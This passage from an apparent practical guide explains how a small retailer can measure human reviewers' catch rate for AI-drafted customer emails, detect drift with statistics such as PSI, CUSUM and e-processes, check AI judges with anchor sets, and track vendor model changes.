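In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, after seeing an AI system's answer. The study varied what appeared beside that answer:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
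|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI alone was right about 60% of the time, so in three of the four conditions people would have scored higher by accepting every answer. The language model's explanations raised accuracy above that level, but participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The result probably depends on the task, since a reader can find the faulty step in the reasoning for an LSAT answer, while an explanation that cites an outdated returns policy may have no faulty step to find.

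Experts can lose accuracy as well. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds with help from an AI classifier (not a language model). The researchers told participants that the classifier was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% in the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

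When the AI scored 90%, participants scored 81%, so their changes made the results worse. As the AI declined, they outscored it but did worse than participants who judged the same sounds without AI. In the last ten cases they scored 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% said without prompting that they had noticed the decline.

General training in AI did not stop ChatGPT's errors from misleading physicians in a trial reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT on the six invented cases. Those whose version contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose version had none.

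Warning people that an AI system can make mistakes seems to do little to stop them following its advice. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases, let them choose a diagnosis, and then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that favoured the other one. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one. The cases had no clearly wrong answer, so the study measures willingness to follow advice rather than how often people catch errors, and these students followed advice less than people usually do. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar result for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

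### Where review has worked

Human review has worked well on medical notes dictated to speech recognition software. According to *For the record*, a review of such tools, clinicians' corrections cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking her own dictation knows what she said and regularly finds errors. A shop employee checking a reply about an order she has never seen has neither advantage, unless the order record is open beside the draft.

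Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients also seem to filter out many of the bad ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automatic checker to drafts for 1,570 messages. The 132 drafts that doctors used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the 1,438 they discarded. The drafts they used had fewer obvious faults, such as another patient's data or an incomplete answer, but a few subtle ones, including a failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common. The counts depend on the checker's accuracy, and doctors may have discarded many drafts for other reasons.

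The drafts may not have saved any time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves. The retailer can check this in an afternoon by timing an employee writing ten replies from scratch.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

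These experiments produced catch rates from under 30% to over 80%, so the shop has to measure its own. It can do this by placing drafts with known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Twenty seeded errors a month take about 80 minutes to review and perhaps an hour to prepare:

1. Choose errors in roughly the proportions found in past audits. If a quarter of real errors are unanswered questions, so are five of the 20 seeds. A set of mistyped digits would have given Beck and colleagues a catch rate of 82%, and a set of broken rules 31%.
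2. Build each seed from an old email and its wrong draft, with new names, dates and order details. Assign it to an invented customer whose email address belongs to the shop. A real customer's email won't do, because she is waiting for an answer.
3. Give the list of seeds to someone who is not reviewing that week. Set the software to block outgoing mail and refunds for every order on the list.
4. Before the first round, approve one seed on purpose and make sure that nothing leaves the shop.
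5. Add about one seed per working day, so that reviewers don't meet a cluster of them.
6. Record what the reviewer does, then show her the error. Remove the seeds from the log before calculating any other figure.

Adding 20 seeds makes 70 of 320 drafts wrong, or 22% instead of 17%. That increase is small, but a larger one could affect how people review. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues mixed in cell images with known answers and told participants after each one whether they had been right. When half of the known images were cancerous, instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. A shop that seeds heavily may therefore make its reviewers more suspicious, and should reread some of the drafts those reviewers change to check that the changes were needed.

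The owner should tell the reviewers beforehand how many seeds there will be, what they are for and who will see the results. This may make reviewers more careful, so the measured catch rate is probably a little too high, but secret tests could damage trust within a 12-person firm more than they improve accuracy. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column, advises using such measurements to develop reviewers instead of punishing them. This advice also makes sense statistically, because if one of two reviewers catches seven of her ten seeds, the 95% interval for her catch rate is 40% to 89%, far too wide to rank her against the other.

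For the shop as a whole, 14 catches out of 20 give an interval of 48% to 85% for the catch rate. If the triggers flag 50 of the 80 errors, the retailer would be sending between 37 and 56 wrong replies a month. At the same catch rate, the interval narrows to 57% to 80% after three months, with 42 catches out of 60, and to 64% to 75% after a year. One month of data can still be enough to show whether review pays for itself, because 11 or more catches out of 20 put the whole interval above 30%.

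### What a low rate of changes can mean

Without seeded errors, an owner can't tell what share of wrong drafts reviewers catch from how often they change a draft. Suppose reviewers changed ten of last month's 300 drafts, each time to fix a real error. The log would look the same whether 12 drafts were wrong and reviewers caught nearly all of them, or 50 were wrong and they caught a fifth.

To find out, the second employee can read a random 30 of the 290 drafts that reviewers approved unchanged, which takes 90 minutes. In the first case, only two of the 290 are wrong, and she will probably find no errors. In the second, 40 are wrong, and she should find about four, with only about a 1% chance of finding none.

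A high rate of changes is also ambiguous, because some reviewers rewrite greetings but overlook wrong deadlines. Time spent on a draft is not a much better measure, since participants in Beck and colleagues' study took equally long over right and wrong judgements. Employee B's 35 seconds on the jacket draft look careless only because the draft was wrong, and she might have approved a correct one just as fast.

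### Changing how people review

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer reduces automation bias, and found that it did not. Half of their participants classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The group's unaided judgement had not declined, so many of them must have abandoned correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. An employee who can look up the order has more reason to trust her own answer than a listener judging a faint murmur. She could note the deadline or amount before opening a few high-stakes drafts, and the firm could use the seeds to check over several months whether this helps.

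The case for showing the source beside the claim is stronger, though most of the evidence is indirect. Lonkar proposes giving reviewers the extracted value and the exact part of the document it came from, but has not tested this on people. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 69% of participants missed the figure that broke a rule, even with the full rules in view. The retailer's screen should therefore do more than link to the policy. For the jacket, it could show "delivered 22 September, asked 12 October, 20 days, limit 14" on one line beside the draft's promise. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when following them took less effort than doing the task and people had a reason to care about the result.

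A checklist should name specific errors. For example, it could include "Compare the number of days with the policy" instead of "Check the draft for accuracy." In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code, and they were often highly confident while they missed defects that produced no error message. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. Teaching reviewers where the system tends to fail may help them choose what to look for, but Stringham and colleagues found that such lessons helped people anticipate a model's errors without improving the combined accuracy of person and model.

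The first item on the list could be to read the customer's email before the draft. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people working with a language model that gave them plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much often skipped reading the task, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false information even after hesitating. People reject fewer errors when rejecting means extra work, so the retailer's screen should have a "stop" button that is as quick to use as the "approve" button. A reviewer who hesitates can then stop the draft, and someone can write the correct reply later.

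The case for short queues comes from research on watching for rare signals, so we don't know how many emails are too many. Spreading the drafts over the week adds no work, however. There is even less direct evidence for rotation. One reason to try it comes from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that long use of automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it. The two employees could take turns reviewing, and whoever isn't reviewing could write a few replies about returns from scratch.

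A second review of every draft would cost more than it saves. After the first review, 15 of the 265 approved drafts (5.7%) are still wrong. Reading an approved draft again costs 3 euros and saves an average of 0.057 × 42, or about 2.40 euros. The saving would be smaller if both employees tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when they share habits and gaps in knowledge. A second reader makes sense for drafts about injuries or large refunds.

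### When the owner is the reviewer

In many small firms the only possible reviewer is the owner, who may also have written the prompt. She has the authority to stop a draft and knows the business well. But if she wrongly believes that the returns period is 30 days, she will have put that in the prompt, will approve drafts that repeat it, and will mark them as correct in the audit. She would not find the error by reading more drafts on her own. She can reduce the risk by checking drafts against the published policy and the order record instead of her memory, and by looking at later outcomes, such as parcels that the warehouse refused.

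She can also seed errors for herself. If she prepares 60 in one sitting and has the software add 20 a month at random, she will have forgotten many of them by the time they appear. A language model can also alter correct drafts and store the list of changes where she doesn't see it, although its errors may be unlike the real ones. Both methods test her attention, but she needs another person to catch errors she doesn't recognize as errors. A part-time colleague or the firm's bookkeeper could check 30 approved replies against the policy twice a year, which takes three hours in total.

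## Detecting drift in inputs, outputs and error rates

The retailer's error rate, review triggers and catch rate all come from past drafts, so they apply to this month's drafts only if little has changed. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the difficulties of monitoring. It is difficult for a small firm partly because its best evidence is scarce. The employee has about 100 graded drafts a month that show errors directly, and must otherwise rely on indirect signs in about 2,000 ungraded emails and drafts.

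### Three changes that can happen separately

The emails can change. If refund questions rise from 10% to 20% of the retailer's traffic after a sale, and the system answers them as well as other emails, it still gets 4% of drafts wrong and the change does no harm. But if the share of Dutch emails rises from 5% to 15%, the overall error rate rises from 4% to 6.7%, even though the system handles each language as well as before.

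The right answer can also change, which researchers call concept drift. When the shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers kept asking the same questions in the same words and the system kept drafting the same replies, but every draft that promised 30 days was now wrong.

Finally, the error rate can rise while the emails and the right answers stay the same, for example because the vendor has replaced the model. Errors cost the shop money, but the employee can measure their rate only by grading drafts. The overall rate can also stay level while errors rise for one kind of email and fall for another. If the shop improves its replies about parcels in the same month that Dutch emails increase, the total might stay at 4% while more Dutch customers get wrong answers.

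### Signals that need no grading

Banks have long monitored their models' inputs because they have to wait to learn whether the predictions were right. A bank that expects five of its 100 borrowers to default within a year won't know if it was right until the year is over. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks meanwhile check whether this year's applicants still resemble those whose data they used to build the model.

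The retailer's log already contains several signals of this kind:

| Signal | What a change could mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic mix | More questions that the system answers badly | A sale or a holiday |
| Length of emails and drafts | A new model that writes differently | A new contact form |
| Refusals (drafts that say the system can't help) | A missing policy file | More questions about things the shop doesn't sell |
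| Escalations (drafts that set off a review trigger) | More doubtful drafts | More expensive orders |
| Reviewer edits | Worse drafts | A new reviewer who rewrites greetings |
| Repeat contacts (customers who write again within a week) | Wrong or incomplete replies | A delivery strike |

These signals cover every email, so chance affects them less than it affects the audit. If a firm receives 2,000 emails a month and 10% are refund questions in the long run, the monthly share will usually fall between 8.7% and 11.3%, so a rise to 20% is clearly not due to chance.

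Repeat contacts are only loosely connected to errors. Suppose 120 customers write again in a normal month, and a third of wrong replies lead to a second email. If errors double from 80 to 160, repeat contacts rise by about 27, to 147. Chance alone could raise them to about 140, so even a doubling of errors would be hard to notice.

A signal can also move because the firm has changed how it measures that signal. If someone edits the helpdesk's sorting rules so that exchanges count as refunds, the share of refund questions jumps even though customers are asking for the same things. du Pisanie and colleagues point out that stability measures cannot distinguish this from a real change in the population, so someone has to investigate the cause.

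### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) summarizes a change in a whole set of shares, such as the topic mix, in one number. For each group, the employee calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

and adds up the results. When refund questions rise from 10% to 20%, they contribute 0.10 × ln(2), or 0.069. All other questions fall from 90% to 80% and contribute −0.10 × ln(0.889), or 0.012. The index is therefore 0.08.

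Under the customary rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and more than 0.25 means a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace this rule to a textbook on credit scoring. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. Under either version, the retailer would ignore a doubling of its refund questions.

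The limits of 0.1 and 0.25 stay the same however many emails or groups there are. With two groups and 2,000 emails, the index would exceed 0.002 by chance only about 5% of the time, so 0.08 is overwhelming evidence that the mix has changed. But if the employee sorts the 100 Dutch emails into ten topics of similar size, the index will exceed 0.1 by chance in more than a third of months. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a better method. A computer draws many random samples of the same size from the old shares, calculates the index for each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

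Small groups can also distort the index. If a topic grows from 0.5% to 5% of emails, the index is 0.11, so the shop gets an alarm for 90 extra emails, even though 200 extra refund questions caused none. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns of false alarms from such small groups. If a topic was absent from the old month, the index is infinite. The employee can avoid both problems by merging small topics into "other", as long as she reads a few of the emails in that group.

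For a small firm, the overlap between the two months may be easier to use. The firm takes the smaller of the old and new shares for each topic and adds these up. In the refund example, this gives 10% + 80% = 90%, so a tenth of the traffic has moved from one topic to another. Du Pisanie and colleagues like this measure because people without statistical training can understand it.

### Comparing lengths and meanings

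The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares measurements that have an order, such as the length of an email. For every possible length, the software calculates the share of last month's emails and the share of this month's that were that length or shorter. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of September's emails had 50 words or fewer, compared with 45% of October's, the largest gap is at least 15 points. With 2,000 emails in each month, a gap of 4.3 points is enough to be significant at the 5% level.

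With enough data, the test detects differences too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would act on such a difference. The retailer is too small for this to be a serious problem, but it should still look at the size of the difference before the p-value.

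Neither measure would reveal a topic that nobody has defined. To find one, the shop can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software finds the emails from this month whose embeddings are furthest from those of any email in an earlier month, and the employee reads the top 20. If ten of them concern a recalled lamp, she has found a new topic in half an hour. She can't tell from the distances alone what has changed, and if the vendor updates the embedding model, she has to recalculate the earlier month's embeddings before comparing.

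### A control chart for graded drafts

None of these signals show whether the drafts are wrong more often. For that, the employee can plot the errors from each monthly audit on a control chart, a graph with a limit that ordinary chance variation should rarely cross. Factories commonly set the limit three standard deviations above the normal rate. With a normal rate p and n graded drafts, it is

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

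For a 4% error rate and 100 drafts, the limit is 0.04 + 3 × 0.0196, or 9.9%, so ten errors raise an alarm. If the true rate stays at 4%, this happens about once in 12 years.

The drawback is that the alarm responds slowly. If the error rate doubles to 8%, each audit has only about a 28% chance of finding ten or more errors, so the alarm takes 3.6 months on average. During that time the shop sends about 290 more wrong drafts than usual, before any review, at a potential cost of 17,000 euros. The chance that six months pass without an alarm is one in seven.

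The shop could lower the limit to two standard deviations, or eight errors. This would halve the average delay to 1.8 months but cause a false alarm about every 21 months. The lower limit is probably better for this shop, because investigating a false alarm might take only an afternoon, which is less harmful than another two months of doubled errors.

The shop also has to estimate the normal error rate, and even a year of audits leaves it uncertain. If the true rate is 5.3%, the upper end of the year's interval, the three-standard-deviation limit gives a false alarm about every two years instead of every 12. The chart has no lower limit, because three standard deviations below 4% is less than zero, so one month without errors doesn't show that the system has improved.

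### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

Monthly error counts of eight, seven and nine would all stay below a limit of ten, but together they are suspicious. The control chart does not flag them because it treats each month separately. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the excess above the expected level from month to month. In an example in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the sum stays close to zero for seven samples and climbs noticeably from the eighth, when the process average increases.

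The employee chooses a reference value k and an alarm level h. Each month she calculates

new sum = old sum + errors − k

and replaces any negative result with zero. The usual value for k is the normal level plus half the increase she wants to catch, according to the help pages of SigmaXL, a spreadsheet add-in. The retailer normally finds four errors and wants to notice eight, so k is 6. Suppose it sets the alarm level at 5, and the true error rate doubles at the start of November:

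| Month | Errors in 100 | Errors − 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| September | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| October | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| November | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| December | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| January | 9 | +3 | 6: alarm |

September's seven errors raise the sum slightly, and October's good result returns it to zero. The sum then rises three months in a row and passes 5 in January, though no single month had ten errors. Since the sum was last at zero in October, the problem probably began around the start of November, and the employee should look in the list of changes for something that happened around then.

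The documentation of SAS, a maker of statistical software, describes how to choose h and k by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long while all is well and short after a shift. For the retailer's monthly audit of 100 drafts, the run lengths are:

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm at 4% | Average delay at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more errors in a month | 146 months | 3.6 months |
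| Eight or more errors in a month | 21 months | 1.8 months |
| CUSUM with alarm level 5 | 208 months | 3.1 months |
| CUSUM with alarm level 3 | 42 months | 2.1 months |

CUSUM with an alarm level of 5 detects drift sooner than the ten-error chart and gives fewer false alarms. With a level of 3, it takes slightly longer than the eight-error chart but gives half as many false alarms. The gain is modest because 100 drafts a month is too little data for any formula to do much better. But the calculation takes a minute, and the shop has already graded the drafts.

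### Why repeated testing produces false alarms

An employee who compares each month's error rate with the old one might use an ordinary significance test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time she runs it if nothing has changed. If she repeats the test every month on new drafts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If she tests every week, it is 93%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually give a false alarm for a stable model.

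Testing several signals at once produces more false alarms, just as checking many slices does. If the six ungraded signals vary independently, at least one will look unusual at the 5% level by chance in about one month in four. The employee should therefore treat an unusual signal as a reason to read some drafts, not as proof of a fault.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how often false alarms came from a drift test that Li describes as the industry's default. The test compares the most recent grades with a baseline every time a new grade arrives. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one data set and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 runs on the first data set raised the alarm before the change happened.

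### Tests that stay valid at every look

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the employee may check as often as she likes. It can be thought of as a series of bets. She starts with one imaginary euro and, before grading each draft, bets that it will be wrong. Each wrong draft doubles her money, and each right one multiplies it by 0.958. If 4% of drafts are wrong, she should expect no gain, since 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 is about 1.

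If the bets are fair, her chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most one in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. She can therefore check after every draft and raise an alarm at 20 euros, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long she monitors.

In the example above, suppose she starts betting with her euro in November. She has 5.10 euros after eight errors in 100 drafts that month, 12.50 after seven more in December, and about 133 after nine in January. She reaches 20 euros during January, the same month as the CUSUM alarm.

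But if she had started in August, she would have lost most of her euro in the three good months and had only 11 euros at the end of January. After a year at 4%, she would have less than a millionth of a euro left, and a later rise in errors would take many months to show. CUSUM does nearly the same calculation but never lets the sum fall below zero, so it reacts faster but gives up the guarantee. A shop that prefers the e-process could restart it every quarter and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

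The guarantee also depends on assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor of this kind on software that continually corrected forecasts, such as those of weather and electricity use. The guarantee required that the order of the monitor's data carry no information. On artificial data that met this requirement, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real data it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the textbook guarantee would allow about seven. The real data could have contained some natural changes, but the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on drift-free artificial data after the forecasting software had processed it.

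The retailer's emails break the same assumption when many of them concern one broken-down van. Its random audit sample largely avoids this problem if the employee also grades the drafts in random order. Han and Qu also found that most of the damage came from the automatic response to the alarms, which made one brief error 12 times worse. A shop should not let an alarm change its prompt or switch models until a person has checked the alarm.

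### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

The methods so far use only the drafts that a person has graded. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI model's grades for the rest. At each step, the method corrects the AI model's average grade using a small sample that a person has graded. The same prediction-powered correction can improve the estimate from a monthly audit.

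The monitor keeps a running average of the corrected error rate since the start and calculates a lower bound for it that stays valid at every look. It also calculates an upper bound for the error rate before launch. The user chooses how much deterioration to tolerate, and the monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound now > upper bound before launch + tolerated increase

A change in topics that does not affect the error rate should rarely cause an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that harmless shifts should not lead to expensive interventions.

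Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions from standard tests. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, they introduced harder questions, and the model's average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at around step 500 on average, compared with 530 for a version that used only the true labels. More accurate grading models shortened the delay further, and with the best one the alarm came at about step 450.

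The AI grades saved about 30 human grades, or 90 minutes at the retailer's pace. Both versions still needed more than 200 human grades after the limit was passed, which would take the retailer over two months. The experiment also allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25%, compared with the usual 5%, and a stricter setting would delay the alarm. Zhang and colleagues' analysis shows that a grading model that agrees poorly with the true labels can make detection slower than using the labels alone.

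The running average also responds slowly when a system has worked well for a long time. If the retailer has had 12 months at 4% and then three at 8%, the average since the start is only 4.8%. With a tolerated increase of two percentage points, it would take another nine months at 8% for the average to reach the 6% limit. The retailer would have to restart the average regularly, as with the e-process.

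### When the judge changes instead of the drafts

If a shop uses an AI judge to monitor its drafts, a change in the flagged rate can also come from drift in the judge. The retailer's judge normally flags 160 of 2,000 drafts. If the number of wrong drafts doubles from 80 to 160 and the judge stays the same, it flags 220. If the drafts stay the same but an update makes the judge pass 92% of correct drafts instead of 95%, it flags about 218. The owner can't tell from the flagged rate whether to repair the drafting system or the judge.

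An anchor set can distinguish the two. The shop sets aside the 48 wrong drafts and about 350 right ones from a year of audits and has the judge regrade them every month. The drafts never change, so a shift in their grades has to come from the judge. In the example, the judge would flag about 28 of the right drafts, up from about 18. Regrading 400 drafts costs between 60 cents and 20 dollars, depending on the model.

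A judge may also give slightly different grades each time, so the employee should run the set twice on the same day to see how much the results vary. A set of 100 correct drafts would be too small, because the number flagged would rise only from 5 to 8.

### Testing whether anchor sets find the cause

Li tested this idea on 1,498 chatbot replies and 1,498 summaries that people had already rated. One e-process monitored the judge's scores for new items, and a second monitored its scores for 200 anchors, one of which the judge regraded after every fifth new item. Li's rule attributed the drift to the judge if both e-processes raised an alarm within a set number of items of each other or if only the anchor e-process did, and to the system if only the new-item e-process did.

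Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. Li made two real changes to the judge. One replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The other kept the model but told it to grade more strictly. In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the system's outputs also got worse. The correct verdict in those runs was still "judge" because nobody can trust the other alarm until the judge is fixed.

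| Change to the judge | Chatbot replies: judge blamed | Summaries: judge blamed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

Li's text gives the last figure as 240 of 240, but the detailed results add up to 120. The ten summary runs that missed the new model raised no alarm, so nobody would have blamed the drafts. When nothing changed, the anchors gave a false alarm in two of 60 runs. A traditional detector related to CUSUM also gave few false alarms, but it detected the new model in only 8% of the runs on replies and 40% of those on summaries.

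The results depended heavily on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors, and one regraded after every 20th item, the method detected the new model in only 7% of runs. In a test with a larger, artificial change to the judge, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs on replies, because the alarm for new items went off long before the anchors showed the change. A small firm can avoid this timing problem by regrading its whole anchor set before acting on any rise in the flagged rate.

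Li also tested a fault that affected only the helpfulness of replies to creative-writing requests. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this fault, even when the stronger judge graded 30% of the items, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it in about 72% of runs. The retailer's control chart has the same weakness as the pooled monitor. If the error rate for Dutch drafts doubles from 30% to 60%, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 5.5%, and the monthly audit has about a 5% chance of finding ten errors. A separate sample of 30 Dutch drafts, with its own three-standard-deviation limit of 17 errors, would raise an alarm about 71% of the time.

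These experiments were partly synthetic. The changes to the judge were real, but Li simulated declines in the system by selecting low-scoring items from existing data, and chose when each change happened. A live system might get worse gradually, or in ways the judge can't detect. Both judges were Gemini models. The new model was more lenient, and the monitor for new items checked only for falling scores, so switching models could hardly have caused Li's rule to attribute the change to the system. The test with the stricter prompt is therefore better evidence that anchors can identify the cause.

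Anchors can also go out of date. Drafts that correctly promised 30 days in August would be wrong under September's policy, and a judge that checked them against the new policy would seem to have become stricter. The retailer should store each anchor with the policy and order record that applied when a person graded it, and give the judge those documents. It should also replace some anchors each year, because a set of last year's emails doesn't show how the judge handles this year's products.

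## Detecting changes to the model or the prompt

The retailer's anchor set shows whether its AI judge has changed. To detect changes in the drafting system, the retailer needs a reference set, a fixed collection of emails with agreed correct answers that it reruns through the system. The control chart takes about two months to reveal a doubling of the error rate, because new emails have to arrive and someone has to grade the drafts. A reference set can reveal the problem the same day if it contains the kinds of email that the change affects.

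### What can change while the firm does nothing

A vendor can change a model without changing the name a firm uses to access it. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an alias that always points to the latest stable version of Gemini. OpenAI's *Model release notes* announce an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API (which a firm's own software uses to send requests), that changed the tone of the model's answers and the order of information in them. Employees who use ChatGPT directly have even less control. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns them that even subtle changes may affect workflows.

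A vendor can also add instructions that the firm never sees. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the model, asked for the date through the API, answered correctly although the date had not been supplied. A developer's complaint, *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, reports that switching on OpenAI's search tool adds about 4,400 tokens of text, including a date that overrides the firm's own. Because that date is in UTC, an American shop's model would use the next day's date every evening and could refuse a return on the last permitted day.

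The software and machines that run the model can also develop faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Safety filters change too. Users complained that ChatGPT had begun to pass emotionally sensitive or legally complex conversations to a more cautious model, according to *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025). If a similar filter reacted to the retailer's emails about injuries or lawyers, it would affect few drafts, but they would be the most important ones.

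When the helpdesk vendor rebuilds the search index that the system uses to find policy documents, the same email may bring up a different file. The vendor can also retire the model.

### Version pinning and vendors' notice periods

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", instead of an alias. It usually takes a one-line change in the settings and stops the vendor's next release from reaching customers before the firm has tested it. But the pinned version works only until the vendor retires it.

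OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. However, its schedule gives GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum objected that this comes "without required notice". A shop using GPT-4.1 mini as its cheap AI judge would have to replace and retest the judge by 14 January.

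Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to the current edition of its *Model deprecations*. An earlier edition promised at least six months, so a firm shouldn't assume that the notice period will stay the same. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not plan to retire each current model, usually about a year after release. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer through their cloud services.

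A provider may retire a model at a bad time for a retailer. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 after two months' notice, and OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 11 December, in the shop's busiest month. The shop should put such dates in its calendar and test the replacement model by October.

A request to a retired Claude model fails, so the shop would notice within minutes. If a provider instead redirects requests to another model, the change is harder to notice because replies keep arriving. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice that Google will automatically send requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to version 1.2 from 3 December 2026.

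Pinning the model version does not cover the vendor's hidden instructions, the serving software, the safety filters or the search index. A firm that rents a finished helpdesk program may not be able to pin anything. It can ask the vendor which model version the program uses and whether the vendor announces changes, but it will depend mostly on its reference set to detect them.

### Building a reference set

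Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. The retailer, after a year of audits, could build a set of 100:

1. Draw 60 emails at random from past audits.
2. Add 30 emails that the system once answered wrongly, including about ten in Dutch.
3. Add ten rare but serious emails, for example about an injury or a request for personal data.
4. Replace personal details with invented ones, and save the order record and policy that applied to each email.
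5. Write each agreed answer as facts that software can look for, such as "refuse the return, limit 14 days". Both employees have to accept the answer.

At four minutes per case, this takes just under seven hours. The employee chose 40 of the cases because they were difficult or serious, so the share the system gets right is not an estimate of its accuracy on live email.

Rerunning an old email can give a misleading result when the answer depends on the date. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. Three did so, but GPT-5 mini gave the date as 12 February, which OpenAI had inserted. If the retailer reruns an October email in December, such a model might refuse a return that was on time. The retailer can avoid this by having its software calculate the days since delivery and put that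 number in the prompt, which should also help with live emails.

The set also needs cases with opposite correct answers, such as returns to accept and returns to refuse. A 2023 dispute shows why. That June, amid complaints that OpenAI's models were getting worse, an OpenAI employee said that the models in the API were static. Willison (2023) noted that the statement did not mention ChatGPT. The next month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

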